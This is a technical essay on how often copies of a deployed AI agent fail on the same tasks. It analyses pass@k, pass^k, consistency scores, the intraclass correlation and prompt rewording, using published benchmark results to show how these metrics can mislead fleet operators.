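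The benchmark also shows that an agent's average success can rise without its copies becoming less likely to all fail together. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on separate tasks of the same kind, which raised its average success from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found no statistically significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20. Before the training, 20 copies would all have failed on about 11% of shared tasks, and that figure seems to have stayed about the same. The gain came mainly from tasks the model could already complete some of the time, while the lowest part of the histogram stayed largely in place.

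### Two sets of coding results

Some studies report pass@k and pass^k for the same k, which makes the results easy to interpret. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 fixed 63.5% of the bugs on average in its better scaffold, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If five copies worked on the same bug, all five would fail on 23.8% of bugs and at least one would fail on 50.9%. If every bug were equally difficult, all five would fail on 0.65% of bugs and at least one would fail on 90%.

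DeepSWE-preview, the weaker agent whose scores appeared earlier, has a pass@5 of 52.9%, so all five copies would fail on 47.1% of bugs. If every bug were equally difficult, all five would fail on only 12%. For both agents, four extra attempts at a failed bug help much less than you would expect from the average success rate.

Other benchmarks report only the average and a single pass^k. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 284 tasks that involve answering questions about a program, writing tests for it or reorganising its code. The marking is strict. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to explain why an email service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. It demonstrated the fault by running the service, but failed because it didn't test what happens when a reply matches no contact.

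In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43.49% of runs and completed 29.2% of tasks in all three runs (pass^3). Raghavendra and colleagues conclude from such drops that the agents don't produce correct answers consistently. That is true of some tasks, but pass^3 would have been only 8.2% if all the tasks had been equally difficult.

They don't report pass@3, but the average and pass^3 together limit what it can be. The two extreme cases are again an agent with some tasks at θ = 0 and one with some tasks at θ = 1, each with a single other success rate on the remaining tasks. For GPT-5.4 in Codex:

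- If the agent never solves 46.9% of the tasks and has θ = 0.82 on the rest, three copies all fail on 47% of shared tasks.
- If it always solves 28.5% of the tasks and has θ = 0.21 on the rest, three copies all fail on 35% of shared tasks.

Apart from sampling error, the true value lies between 35% and 47%, and ρ lies between 0.52 and 0.68. If failures were independent at the same average rate, the value would be 18%. With only three copies, a single pass^k value can rule out independence by a wide margin, but the ranges are much wider for larger fleets.

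Two other agents in the same study have nearly equal averages. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code succeeded in 31.63% of runs and had a pass^3 of 14.4%. Opus 4.6 in a simpler scaffold succeeded in 31.83% and had a pass^3 of 21.1%. By the same calculation, the chance that three copies all fail is 43–55% for Sonnet and 51–61% for Opus. The ranges overlap, so the scores can't prove that Opus's copies are more likely to fail together, but its higher pass^3 is no evidence that they are less likely to.

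### The error of raising the pooled average to a power

Calculating pass^k correctly means finding the probability for each task first and then averaging over the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu warn that raising the average success rate over all runs to the power k generally gives a different quantity.

Their example with two kinds of task shows the size of the error. An agent has θ = 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and θ = 0.8 on the rest, so s = 0.35. The shortcut gives a pass^3 of 0.35³ = 4.3%. The correct value is 0.75 × 0.2³ + 0.25 × 0.8³ = 13.4%, more than three times as high. For joint failure, the shortcut gives 0.65³ = 27%, while the correct value is 0.75 × 0.8³ + 0.25 × 0.2³ = 39%.

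Splitting a benchmark into subject areas barely improves the estimate of pass^20 obtained by raising average success to the 20th power. GPT-5.4's averages in the five areas of Thinkingbox range from 54.6% to 76.3%. Raising each of them to the 20th power and averaging over the tasks gives a pass^20 of 0.1%, compared with 0.02% from the overall average and an observed 25.25%. Most of the variation in θ is between tasks within the same area.

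The shortcut never overestimates pass^k, so it is a cautious choice for someone who needs every run to succeed. But it also never overestimates the chance that all copies fail, so it can understate the risk to a fleet owner. For 20 copies of GPT-5.4 on a shared Thinkingbox task, it gives a joint failure about once in 1.6 billion tasks. In the actual runs, all 20 copies failed on 45 of 507 tasks.

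## Reading consistency scores and intraclass correlation

An agent that completes a task on every run is consistent, and so is one that fails it on every run. Some published scores count both kinds of consistency equally. These scores are useful to a fleet owner because failures that repeat from run to run are the ones that copies share. But since repeated failures raise the score, a better score can go with a higher risk of joint failure.

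### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average of (2θ − 1)² over tasks. A task scores 1 if θ is 0 or 1, and 0 if θ is 0.5. The agent with θ of 1, 0.8 and 0.3 on three tasks scores (1 + 0.36 + 0.16)/3 = 0.51.

The consistency score, C, measures how often two runs of the same task agree. If each run succeeds with probability θ, two runs agree with probability θ² + (1 − θ)², and C = (2θ − 1)² is twice that probability minus 1.

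To connect C with the failure correlation, note that (2θ − 1)² = 1 − 4θ(1 − θ). The average of θ(1 − θ) over tasks is s − pass^2, and because pass^2 = s² + ρs(1 − s), this average equals s(1 − s)(1 − ρ). So

C = 1 − 4s(1 − s)(1 − ρ).

At a fixed average success rate, C rises linearly with ρ. Among the agents with s = 0.9, the even agent (ρ = 0) scores 0.64 and the all-or-nothing agent (ρ = 1) scores 1. A company that chose between them by outcome consistency would pick the all-or-nothing agent, whose copies always fail together. The weak-spot, spread and blind-spot agents all have ρ = 0.3 and score 0.75, although they differ widely in how often eight copies all fail.

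C also depends on the average itself. An agent that fails every task scores 1. If runs are independent and θ is the same on every task, the score is 0.96 for both θ = 0.99 and θ = 0.01. By this formula, outcome consistency depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it.

A reader who knows both C and s can separate the two effects:

ρ = 1 − (1 − C)/(4s(1 − s))

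probability that two copies both fail = (1 − s) − (1 − C)/4.

The second formula takes the probability that the first copy fails and subtracts the probability that only the first fails. For s = 0.9 and C = 0.748, it gives 0.1 − 0.063, or 3.7%. Both formulas need the true C, and an estimate from only a few runs per task tends to be too high.

C can be misleading without s, as results from *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) show. A coding agent attempted four scientific tasks under 432 settings per task, with five runs per setting. A run counted as a success if its result clearly beat a trivial baseline. On a DNA classification task, C was 0.99, but 99.5% of finished runs succeeded, and independent runs with that success rate would score about 0.98. On a task that involved estimating distances to galaxies from images, C was 0.73 and about 46% of finished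 runs succeeded. Independent runs with that success rate would score at most about 0.3, even with the upward bias from so few runs per setting. So runs with the same setting were less consistent on the galaxy task but much more strongly correlated.

### The Princeton results

The Princeton study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench and each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. Separate tests with reworded instructions and faulty tools measured robustness. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users choose it. They concede that an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy, and that its runs might then vary more than those in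 the study.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and even the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. That may be right, but a simpler explanation may follow from the formula for C, because a small model that fails most tasks has a low s(1 − s) and can score well on consistency without any unusual correlation. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation for GAIA's hardest questions, on which some models became more consistent, probably because they nearly always failed.

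The study's online dashboard includes Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a table of 13 agents. The table's outcome scores probably don't follow the formula above, because all 13 are multiples of 1/26, rounded to two decimals, and averages of (2θ − 1)² would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. They look like the share of the 26 tasks on which all of an agent's runs ended the same way. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so the dashboard may still contain the older scores.

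On this reading, the table contains some information about joint failure. One agent has an accuracy of 32.1% and an outcome score of 0.69, so its runs all agreed on 18 tasks. Given its accuracy, between 12 and 16 of those must be tasks that every run failed. Another agent has an accuracy of 78.5% and a score of 0.50, so every run failed on at most three of the same tasks. The dashboard nevertheless ranks the first agent fourth for overall consistency and the second sixth.

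Accuracy explains much of that contrast, so it is fairer to compare two agents with similar accuracies, 59.2% and 56.2%. Their outcome scores are 0.65 and 0.35. The more consistent agent must have failed the same four or more tasks on every run, while the other may have passed every task at least once.

### Similar actions and different outcomes

Some consistency scores compare what an agent does rather than whether it succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues use two. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and the second compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an agent looks up a customer, looks up an order, checks the stock, issues a refund and sends an email. If a second run swaps the first two steps, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. The order scores 0.6 (1 − 2/5), because matching the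 two five-action sequences takes two edits.

Agents generally scored higher on the mix of actions than on their order. Neither score includes the details of an action, so similarity in action sequences does not show that copies succeed and fail together. Two runs can follow the same five steps but refund different amounts, only one of which is correct. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that call tools on 19 tasks, with ten runs of each. It reports an average similarity of 0.87 for the sequence of tools, but only 0.69 for details such as search queries, date formats and the phrasing of messages.

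Conversely, two copies may take different routes through a database and still reach the same wrong answer because both misread the same rule.

The dashboard confirms that the two kinds of consistency can diverge. The agent with the most consistent mix of actions, at 0.89, apparently had the same outcome in all its runs on only 9 of the 26 tasks. The agent with the most consistent outcomes scored 0.88 for its mix of actions but had the same outcome in all its runs on 20 tasks. Across all 13 agents, the scores for the mix of actions lie between 0.82 and 0.89, so they are of very little use for predicting which agent's copies would fail together.

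### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. It splits the variance of the results into two parts:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks).

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the variance between tasks is Var(θ) and the average variance within a task is the mean of θ(1 − θ). These add up to s(1 − s), so the ICC is Var(θ)/(s(1 − s)). This is the same failure correlation ρ that a reader can calculate from s and pass^2.

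The meaning of the intraclass correlation depends on how the researchers group the runs. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs, which leaves about 46% for differences between settings of the agent. That 46% does not estimate ρ for copies of one agent, because those copies all have the same setting.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed the ICC as a standard measure for agents and grouped runs by question. They ran most agents 64 times on each question and one more expensive research agent eight times. The table applies the ICC to their results for two models with web search at GAIA's three difficulty levels. Two copies both fail with probability (1 − s)² + ρs(1 − s), and the last column leaves out the second term.

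| GAIA level | Model | Success rate | ICC | Two copies both fail | Both fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 32% | 14% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 71% | 59% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 39% | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 89% | 87% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 47% | 31% |

On the hardest questions, the ICC roughly doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, yet two copies became much less likely to fail together because GPT-5's lower failure rate outweighed the stronger correlation. A second copy of GPT-5 still gives little protection. If one copy fails a Level 3 question, the other has an 84% chance of failing too, compared with 56% if their failures were independent.

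These figures are rough. Level 3 has only 26 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's success rate runs from 28% to 60%. Mustahsan and colleagues also counted any run longer than two minutes as a failure, so some of the shared failures may come from questions that need more time. A longer limit might remove those failures, but they would still matter to a company whose copies all work under the same limit.

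Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher ICC as evidence that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. But outcome consistency for the same runs falls from 0.83 with GPT-4o to 0.63 with GPT-5. Two copies of GPT-4o agree on 91% of Level 3 questions, nearly always because both fail, while two copies of GPT-5 agree on 82%. The scores move in opposite directions because only the ICC adjusts for how much variance the success rate allows. A claim that an agent has become "more consistent" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the score.

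They also advise developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC improves too, at least when the agent is part of a larger system. This makes sense if later parts of the system depend on predictable behaviour, but it can lead to the wrong choice when copies back each other up. On FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, GPT-5 with web search succeeded in 77% of runs with an ICC of 0.50. GPT-4o with web search succeeded in 64% with an ICC of 0.74. Under this rule, developers would not trust GPT-5's gain in accuracy, because its ICC is lower. But two copies of GPT-5 would both fail on 14% of the questions, compared with 30% for two copies of GPT-4o.

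### ICC values for newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old models, and their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. But ICC values of similar size still occur. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery that calls its tasks "worlds", ran four agents three times on each world. It reports an ICC of 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini on 80 worlds, and 0.45 for GPT and 0.55 for Claude on a smaller selection with one world from each domain. Each agent solved a similar share of worlds in every round, but that is compatible with any ICC, since gains on some worlds can offset losses on others.

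The published Thinkingbox counts also show that the ICC of a current model, GPT-6 Astra, must be above about 0.7, whatever its success rates on the tasks with mixed results. Two copies would then both fail on at least 35% of shared tasks, or twice as often as independent copies with the same average success rate.

An ICC is of little use without the success rate, s. With an ICC of 0.69, two copies both fail on 42% of shared tasks if s = 0.5, but on only 7% if s = 0.9. The ICC also depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent. If evaluators add very easy and very hard tasks to a benchmark, the variance between tasks grows and the ICC rises, although the agent hasn't changed.

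For more than two copies, the ICC and the success rate together still allow a wide range of joint failure rates. GPT-5's Level 3 results are consistent with all copies in a large fleet failing together on anywhere from almost none of the questions to 44% of them.

### Tasks always, sometimes and never solved

A simple way to narrow that range is to sort the tasks into those the agent solved on all runs, on some and on none. As with the Thinkingbox counts, if the agent ran each task n times, the share of tasks it never solved estimates how often n copies would all fail a shared task.

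*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) uses this division for agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. An agent based on GPT-5 was tested ten times on each task of the OSWorld benchmark. It solved about 36% of the tasks every time (pass^10) and about 42% only sometimes, so it solved about 78% at least once (pass@10). It never solved the remaining 22% or so.

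Ten copies of this agent would therefore all fail on about 22% of shared tasks. Its average success rate in another set of runs was 57.6%, so if every task were equally difficult, all ten copies would fail only about once in 5,000 tasks.

Many papers report only the average success rate and the share of tasks solved every time. These two figures limit the possible shares of tasks solved only sometimes and tasks never solved. In a test with three runs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average success rate of 70.2% and solved 61.2% of the tasks every time. The difference of 9 percentage points must come from tasks it solved once or twice, so those tasks make up between 13.5% and 27% of the benchmark. It failed the remaining 12% to 25% every time.

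The boundaries between the groups depend on the number of runs. A task with θ = 0.1 has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. It would then count as never solved, even though about 100 copies in a fleet of 1,000 would complete it. More runs move such tasks into the middle group, so the never-solved share can only shrink.

Making an agent less random can move tasks from the middle group into either the always-solved group or the never-solved group. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed two sources of randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0 and preventing the rounding differences that come from grouping requests. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still solved some tasks in only some of their runs.

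### The case for failing consistently

Rabanser and colleagues argue that repeatable failures are easier to manage. Their example is an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases and refuses it in the other two. The airline can't tell its staff which cases to check, and refused customers may have grounds to complain or sue. An agent that always fails on the same 40% of tasks is less trouble, because developers can reproduce the fault, repair it or keep those tasks away from the agent. Safety engineers have long shared this preference. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires flight-critical software to behave in a repeatable way.

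The argument is strong for failures that a company finds before deployment. If the company can test every kind of request in advance, running each kind once shows which 10% of requests the all-or-nothing agent always fails. Staff can take over those requests, and the agent makes no mistakes on the rest. The even agent is equally likely to fail on any request, so testing can't show which ones to give to staff, and the agent continues to fail one in ten.

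Repairs can also help every copy at once. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote ambiguous instructions to state what the agent had to achieve. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They then compared successful and failed runs and gave the agent a plan based on what had worked. After two rounds, the share reached 65.1%. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first round of plans lowered the share from 67.3% to 63.2%, so a repair for known failures can also break tasks that used to work.

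Now suppose the company's tests cover only 90% of requests, and the all-or-nothing agent also fails on one in ten of the untested requests. Staff take over the requests that failed in testing, which leaves 1% of all requests on which the agent always fails. It makes far fewer mistakes overall than the even agent, but when 1,000 copies receive the same randomly chosen request, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail. With the even agent, about 100 copies fail each time, and almost never many more. Staff who can correct 200 wrong orders a day can therefore handle the even agent's mistakes every day, but not the 1,000 wrong orders on a day when every copy of the all-or-nothing agent fails.

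An agent's own confidence may not help predict which requests are dangerous. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each τ-bench task, most models' answers separated successes from failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. People can predict consistent failure only if they have already seen the agent fail on that kind of task.

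A consistency score also doesn't warn of unrecognised failures if they are the same every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that low outcome consistency could have exposed New York City's chatbot for businesses, which gave illegal advice, because the chatbot gave different answers to the same question. It would have had a perfect consistency score if it had given every business owner the same illegal advice.

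Some of the advantage can remain after deployment if the copies don't all act at once. A company could let one copy handle a new kind of request and check the result before the others start. One check is enough to protect the remaining 999 copies if the agent always fails on that request, but it will miss the problem half the time if the agent fails half the time. The precaution also requires someone who can recognise a wrong result, and enough time to check it before the other copies act. There is no such time when all 1,000 copies install an update at two in the morning.

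## Testing with reworded prompts and worst cases

Most benchmarks use the same wording for every run of a task. But a thousand customers with the same request will phrase it in hundreds of ways, and an agent that handles one phrasing may fail on another. The probability that one run succeeds, θ(x, w), therefore depends on both the task x and the wording w. The chance that copies fail together on a task depends on whether they all receive the same wording.

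### Runs, wordings and tasks

An agent's results vary for three reasons: chance differences between runs of the same wording, differences between wordings of the same task, and differences between tasks. If θ̄(x) is the average of θ(x, w) over the wordings of task x, the variance of a single outcome splits into three parts:

s(1 − s) = run variance + wording variance + task variance.

Run variance is the average of θ(1 − θ). Wording variance is the variance of θ across the wordings of one task, averaged over tasks. Task variance is the variance of θ̄ across tasks.

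When two copies get the same task in the same wording, their failure correlation is the sum of the wording variance and the task variance, divided by s(1 − s). If they share the task but each gets its own wording, the numerator is only the task variance. Run variance is in neither numerator because it never makes copies fail together.

A benchmark with one wording per task can't separate wording variance from task variance. Its pass@k and ICC come from copies that all receive the same wording for a task, so they tend to overstate the correlation between copies when each customer writes their own request.

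The share of variance due to wording depends on what the evaluator measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. Copies of one agent use the same model, so differences between models can be left out. Prompts then account for about 82% of the remaining variance in the originality of the ideas, but only about 31% in their number. Five of the ten prompts used special strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, so plain rewording probably accounts for less.

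### One wording for all copies or one for each

If m copies share a randomly drawn task and a randomly drawn wording, they all fail with probability

E[(1 − θ(x, w))^m], averaged over tasks and wordings.

If they share the task but each copy draws its own wording, a single copy fails with probability 1 − θ̄(x), and they all fail with probability

E[(1 − θ̄(x))^m], averaged over tasks.

Giving all copies the same wording never makes a joint failure less likely than varying the wording between them. Because (1 − θ)^m is a convex function of θ, its average over the wordings of a task is at least as large as its value at the average θ. The two probabilities are equal for tasks where wording makes no difference. These include tasks the agent fails in every wording, so varying the wording doesn't help on those tasks.

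Suppose a task has two equally likely wordings, and a copy succeeds with probability θ = 0.99 on one and θ = 0.5 on the other. If ten copies share a randomly drawn wording, they all fail with probability (0.01¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰)/2, or about 0.0005. If each copy draws its own wording, each fails with probability 0.255, and all ten fail with probability 0.255¹⁰, or about 0.000001.

| Event | One shared wording | A separate wording for each copy |
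|---|---|---|
| All ten copies fail | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 860,000 |
| All ten copies succeed | 45% | 5% |
| At least one copy fails | 55% | 95% |

With 1,000 copies, a shared wording leads to about ten failures half of the time and about 500 the other half. Separate wordings lead to about 255 failures every time. The company whose staff can correct 200 wrong orders would be overwhelmed half of the time with a shared wording and almost always with separate wordings. But the chance that more than half of the copies fail is about one in four with a shared wording and almost zero with separate wordings.

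A company that controls the wording can do better than either by testing both wordings and putting the good one in its template. Then only about ten of the 1,000 copies fail. Varied wording is a useful protection when nobody knows which wordings are bad.

### Rewording compared with running again

To find out whether wording matters beyond chance, an evaluator has to compare answers to different wordings with repeated answers to the same wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* with four models: GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each model answered 402 questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that test for common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The models answered seven wordings of each question, five times per wording, at temperature 0.7.

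Testing with reworded prompts works only if the rewordings keep the original meaning; otherwise they set a different task. Faghih and colleagues had one model write the rewordings and discarded any that were nearly identical to the original. Two other language models and a program that checks logical entailment then had to confirm that the meaning was the same. Human annotators agreed with this procedure on about 97–98% of 1,072 pairs.

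In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question were more likely to differ in correctness when the question was worded differently than when the wording was the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, one answer was right and the other wrong in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which answered only about 1% of questions correctly, so few pairs could differ.

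The Qwen rates are enough to calculate two of the three parts of the variance. Two runs of one wording disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so the run variance is half of 6.6%, or 0.033. The run variance and the wording variance together are half of 17.2%, or 0.086. The wording variance is therefore 0.053, so wording contributed more variation than chance did.

Two copies are 5.3 percentage points more likely to both fail when they share a wording, because the probability that both fail is the average failure rate (1 − s) minus half the disagreement rate. Calculating ρ also requires the average success rate, s. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen-3 8B averaged about 50% on TruthfulQA across wordings. If that also holds for the questions in the later test, ρ is about 0.87 for copies with the same wording, which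 would both fail on 47% of questions, and about 0.66 for copies with separate wordings, which would both fail on 41%. Independent copies would both fail on 25%. Separate wordings reduce joint failures here, but most of the correlation remains because some questions are hard in any wording.

These results cover only question answering and maths. Run variance may matter more when an agent takes thirty steps to complete a task, because chance can change the outcome at more points.

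### Lower reliability with fewer joint failures

Faghih and colleagues call θ̄(x) the accessibility of a question. They define Access@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt uses a randomly drawn wording, and Reliable@k as the probability that all k succeed. These are pass@k and pass^k with θ̄ in place of θ. For a fleet of m copies, 1 − Access@m is therefore the chance that all of them fail when each gets its own randomly drawn wording.

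In the same test, using five different wordings for five attempts, instead of repeating one wording, lowered the chance that all five succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points and the chance that all five fail by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Both chances fell because varied wordings are more likely to produce a mix of successes and failures on the same question. This reduces reliability for a company whose customers need every copy to succeed, but improves it for a company whose copies back each other up.

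With two copies, the chance that both fail is 1 − 2s plus the chance that both succeed, where s is the average success rate. If rewording leaves s unchanged, the two chances fall by the same amount. If rewording also lowers s, joint failures can become more common. For example, if s falls by 3 points and the chance that both succeed falls by 4, the chance that both fail rises by 2 points.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports such falls in the average for 34 models tested on reworded versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. On one of them, MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the reworded questions and only one scored higher. The researchers suspect that models have seen some of the original questions in training. A drop with that cause is better evidence about the benchmark than about how models will handle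 customers' requests, which are all new to them.

### Questions that fail in every wording

The main part of the accessibility study covers more models and includes BFCL, a benchmark in which the model must call a tool correctly. Between 18 and 21 models answered each question once in every wording, and a typical question had seven to ten wordings. The table gives the median model's result on four of the six benchmarks.

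| Benchmark | Correct in the original wording | Correct in every wording | Wrong in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 94% | 78% | 2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71% | 46% | 13% |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 74% | 58% | 16% |

The last column estimates how often a group of copies would all fail if each received a different one of these wordings. Like the never-solved share in repeated runs, this estimate can shrink but not grow as evaluators add wordings.

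Failures on tool calls persisted across wordings more often than failures on maths problems. Of the maths problems that the median model failed in the original wording, it solved 64% in at least one other wording. For tool calls, the figure was 35%. If this pattern extends to agents, giving each copy a different wording will protect a fleet less well than the maths results suggest.

Models with the same average success rate can also differ in how often copies given different wordings fail together. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal averages over all wordings. Given five wordings, GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 percentage points more likely to succeed on all of them, but also 6.8 points more likely to fail on all of them. In 53% of the 118 pairs of models with averages within two points of each other, one model scored higher on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5.

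A change to a model can lower its accuracy while making joint failures rarer. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell from 70.1% to 67.1%. The chance of answering correctly on all five wordings of a question fell from 54.7% to 44.9%, but the chance of failing on all five also fell, from 15.6% to 12.8%. An owner who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, although it would help a fleet whose copies receive different wordings and check one another.

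A language model wrote all of these rewordings, and Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that the rewordings only approximate what real users write. If most customers use one phrasing, a fair estimate of θ̄ has to give that phrasing more weight.

### Open-ended requests

When a request has no single correct answer, evaluators sometimes measure how similar the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, such as writing a metaphor about time, and a program rated how similar the answers were in meaning. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8, whereas random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The paper also includes examples in which reworded requests led to some of the same phrases word for word.

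*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) weakens the evidence that rewording does little to separate the copies of an agent. It found that 20–32% of answer pairs with clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8 because both answered the same prompt. The pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so there may still be a real effect, but the critique doesn't settle the question.

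Similar text is as poor a measure of joint failure as similar actions are. For example, two copies of an agent may both write metaphors about a river, and both metaphors may be acceptable.

### Reworded tasks for agents

There is less evidence on agents that carry out whole tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two agent designs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed flight. When the agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with altered ones. The alterations included rewordings, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the task, so only part of the fall may be due to wording.

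Each percentage covers 160 runs, so the number of failures rose from 5 to 19. Each task had eight runs at each level, so the 19 failures could have come from three tasks that nearly always failed or from 19 tasks that failed once each.

Some of Gupta's other figures suggest that failures were scattered. With no faults in its tools, the simpler agent averaged 87.5% success on travel tasks, with a pass^2 of 75%. Pass@2 is therefore 2 × 87.5% − 75% = 100%, so at least one run in every pair succeeded. The same holds for the other three areas. These figures come from few runs, though, and both models in the study are now old.

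*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) found much larger effects in agents with very vague instructions. The researchers placed agents in folders of public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, and gave them instructions like "Do what you want." They reworded these instructions for two small models. In a scenario about a college's course catalogue, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original wording. It did so in none of ten runs with one rewording and in all ten with another.

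In a separate test with a nearly empty folder, one model spent 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run testing the limits of its environment. With a reworded prompt, it spent 0.0 to 0.1. These are rates of behaviour rather than failure, since whether asking for an instruction is a failure depends on what the owner wants. But they show that a single sentence can determine whether nearly all copies do something or nearly none do.

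The same study also shows that such comparisons can mislead. In one scenario, Llama-3.1-8B produced a file or set itself a task in 53% of runs with the original wording and in 80–100% after rewording. But when Kozachek and Srivastava repeated the original wording later, the rate was 100%. Either something else changed between the two sessions or the first 15 runs were unusual, so an evaluator should run the original and the new wording in the same session. The contrast between Qwen's two rewordings, with none of its runs under one and all under the other, is more convincing because both were tested in the same round.

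Kozachek and Srivastava varied the standing instructions. In a fleet, these usually come from the company, so every copy has the same ones even if every customer writes a different request. The chance of joint failure in such a fleet lies between the values given by the two formulas, because the effects of customers' wordings can average out within a task, but a bad sentence in the standing instructions affects every copy.

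### What a ratio of averages hides

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing average accuracy on reworded instructions by average accuracy on the originals. A ratio of 1 means that the average did not fall, but the agent may have succeeded on different tasks.

For example, suppose an agent always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks in the original wording and on 80 in a second wording, and always fails on the rest. The ratio is 1. If the same 20 tasks fail in both wordings, ten copies all fail on 20% of shared tasks, whether or not they share a wording. If a different 20 tasks fail in each wording, ten copies that share a wording also all fail on 20% of tasks, but ten copies that each draw one of the two wordings at random all fail on an average of about 0.04%.

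Rewording can change the results on many individual questions while average accuracy stays nearly the same. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models in their earlier paper and found that rewording typically changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, while up to 23% of questions changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. They also compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all wordings. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, these results differed on 16.5% of questions, but accuracy differed by only half a percentage point because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. This evidence again comes from question answering and maths.

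Stable rankings are no more informative. Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording hardly changed the order of the 34 models. Yet on average, a model chose at least two different answers across the six wordings of a question on 15–30% of questions. (Some of these were changes from one wrong answer to another, so the share that affects success is smaller.)

A fleet owner needs four counts instead of the ratio: tasks the agent completes under both wordings, only the original, only the new one, and neither. With one run per wording, the share of tasks it fails under both estimates how often two copies would both fail if one received the original wording and the other received the new one. Evaluators already have these results when they calculate the ratio, so they could publish them without running more tests.

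### Worst-case scores

A worst-case score is an agent's success on the least favourable of several versions of a task, averaged over tasks. The versions may differ in wording or in other ways, such as the order of the details. In the example with θ = 0.99 and θ = 0.5, the worst-case score for the task is 0.5. A low score is evidence that bad inputs exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are or how many copies receive the same one.

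The worst-case score also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. Suppose every task has 20 equally common wordings, and the agent always fails on one and always succeeds on the other 19, so its average success rate is 95%. If the evaluator draws five wordings per task at random, allowing repeats, the failing one won't come up in about 77% of tasks, and that will be the worst-case score. With 50 draws, the same agent will score about 8%.

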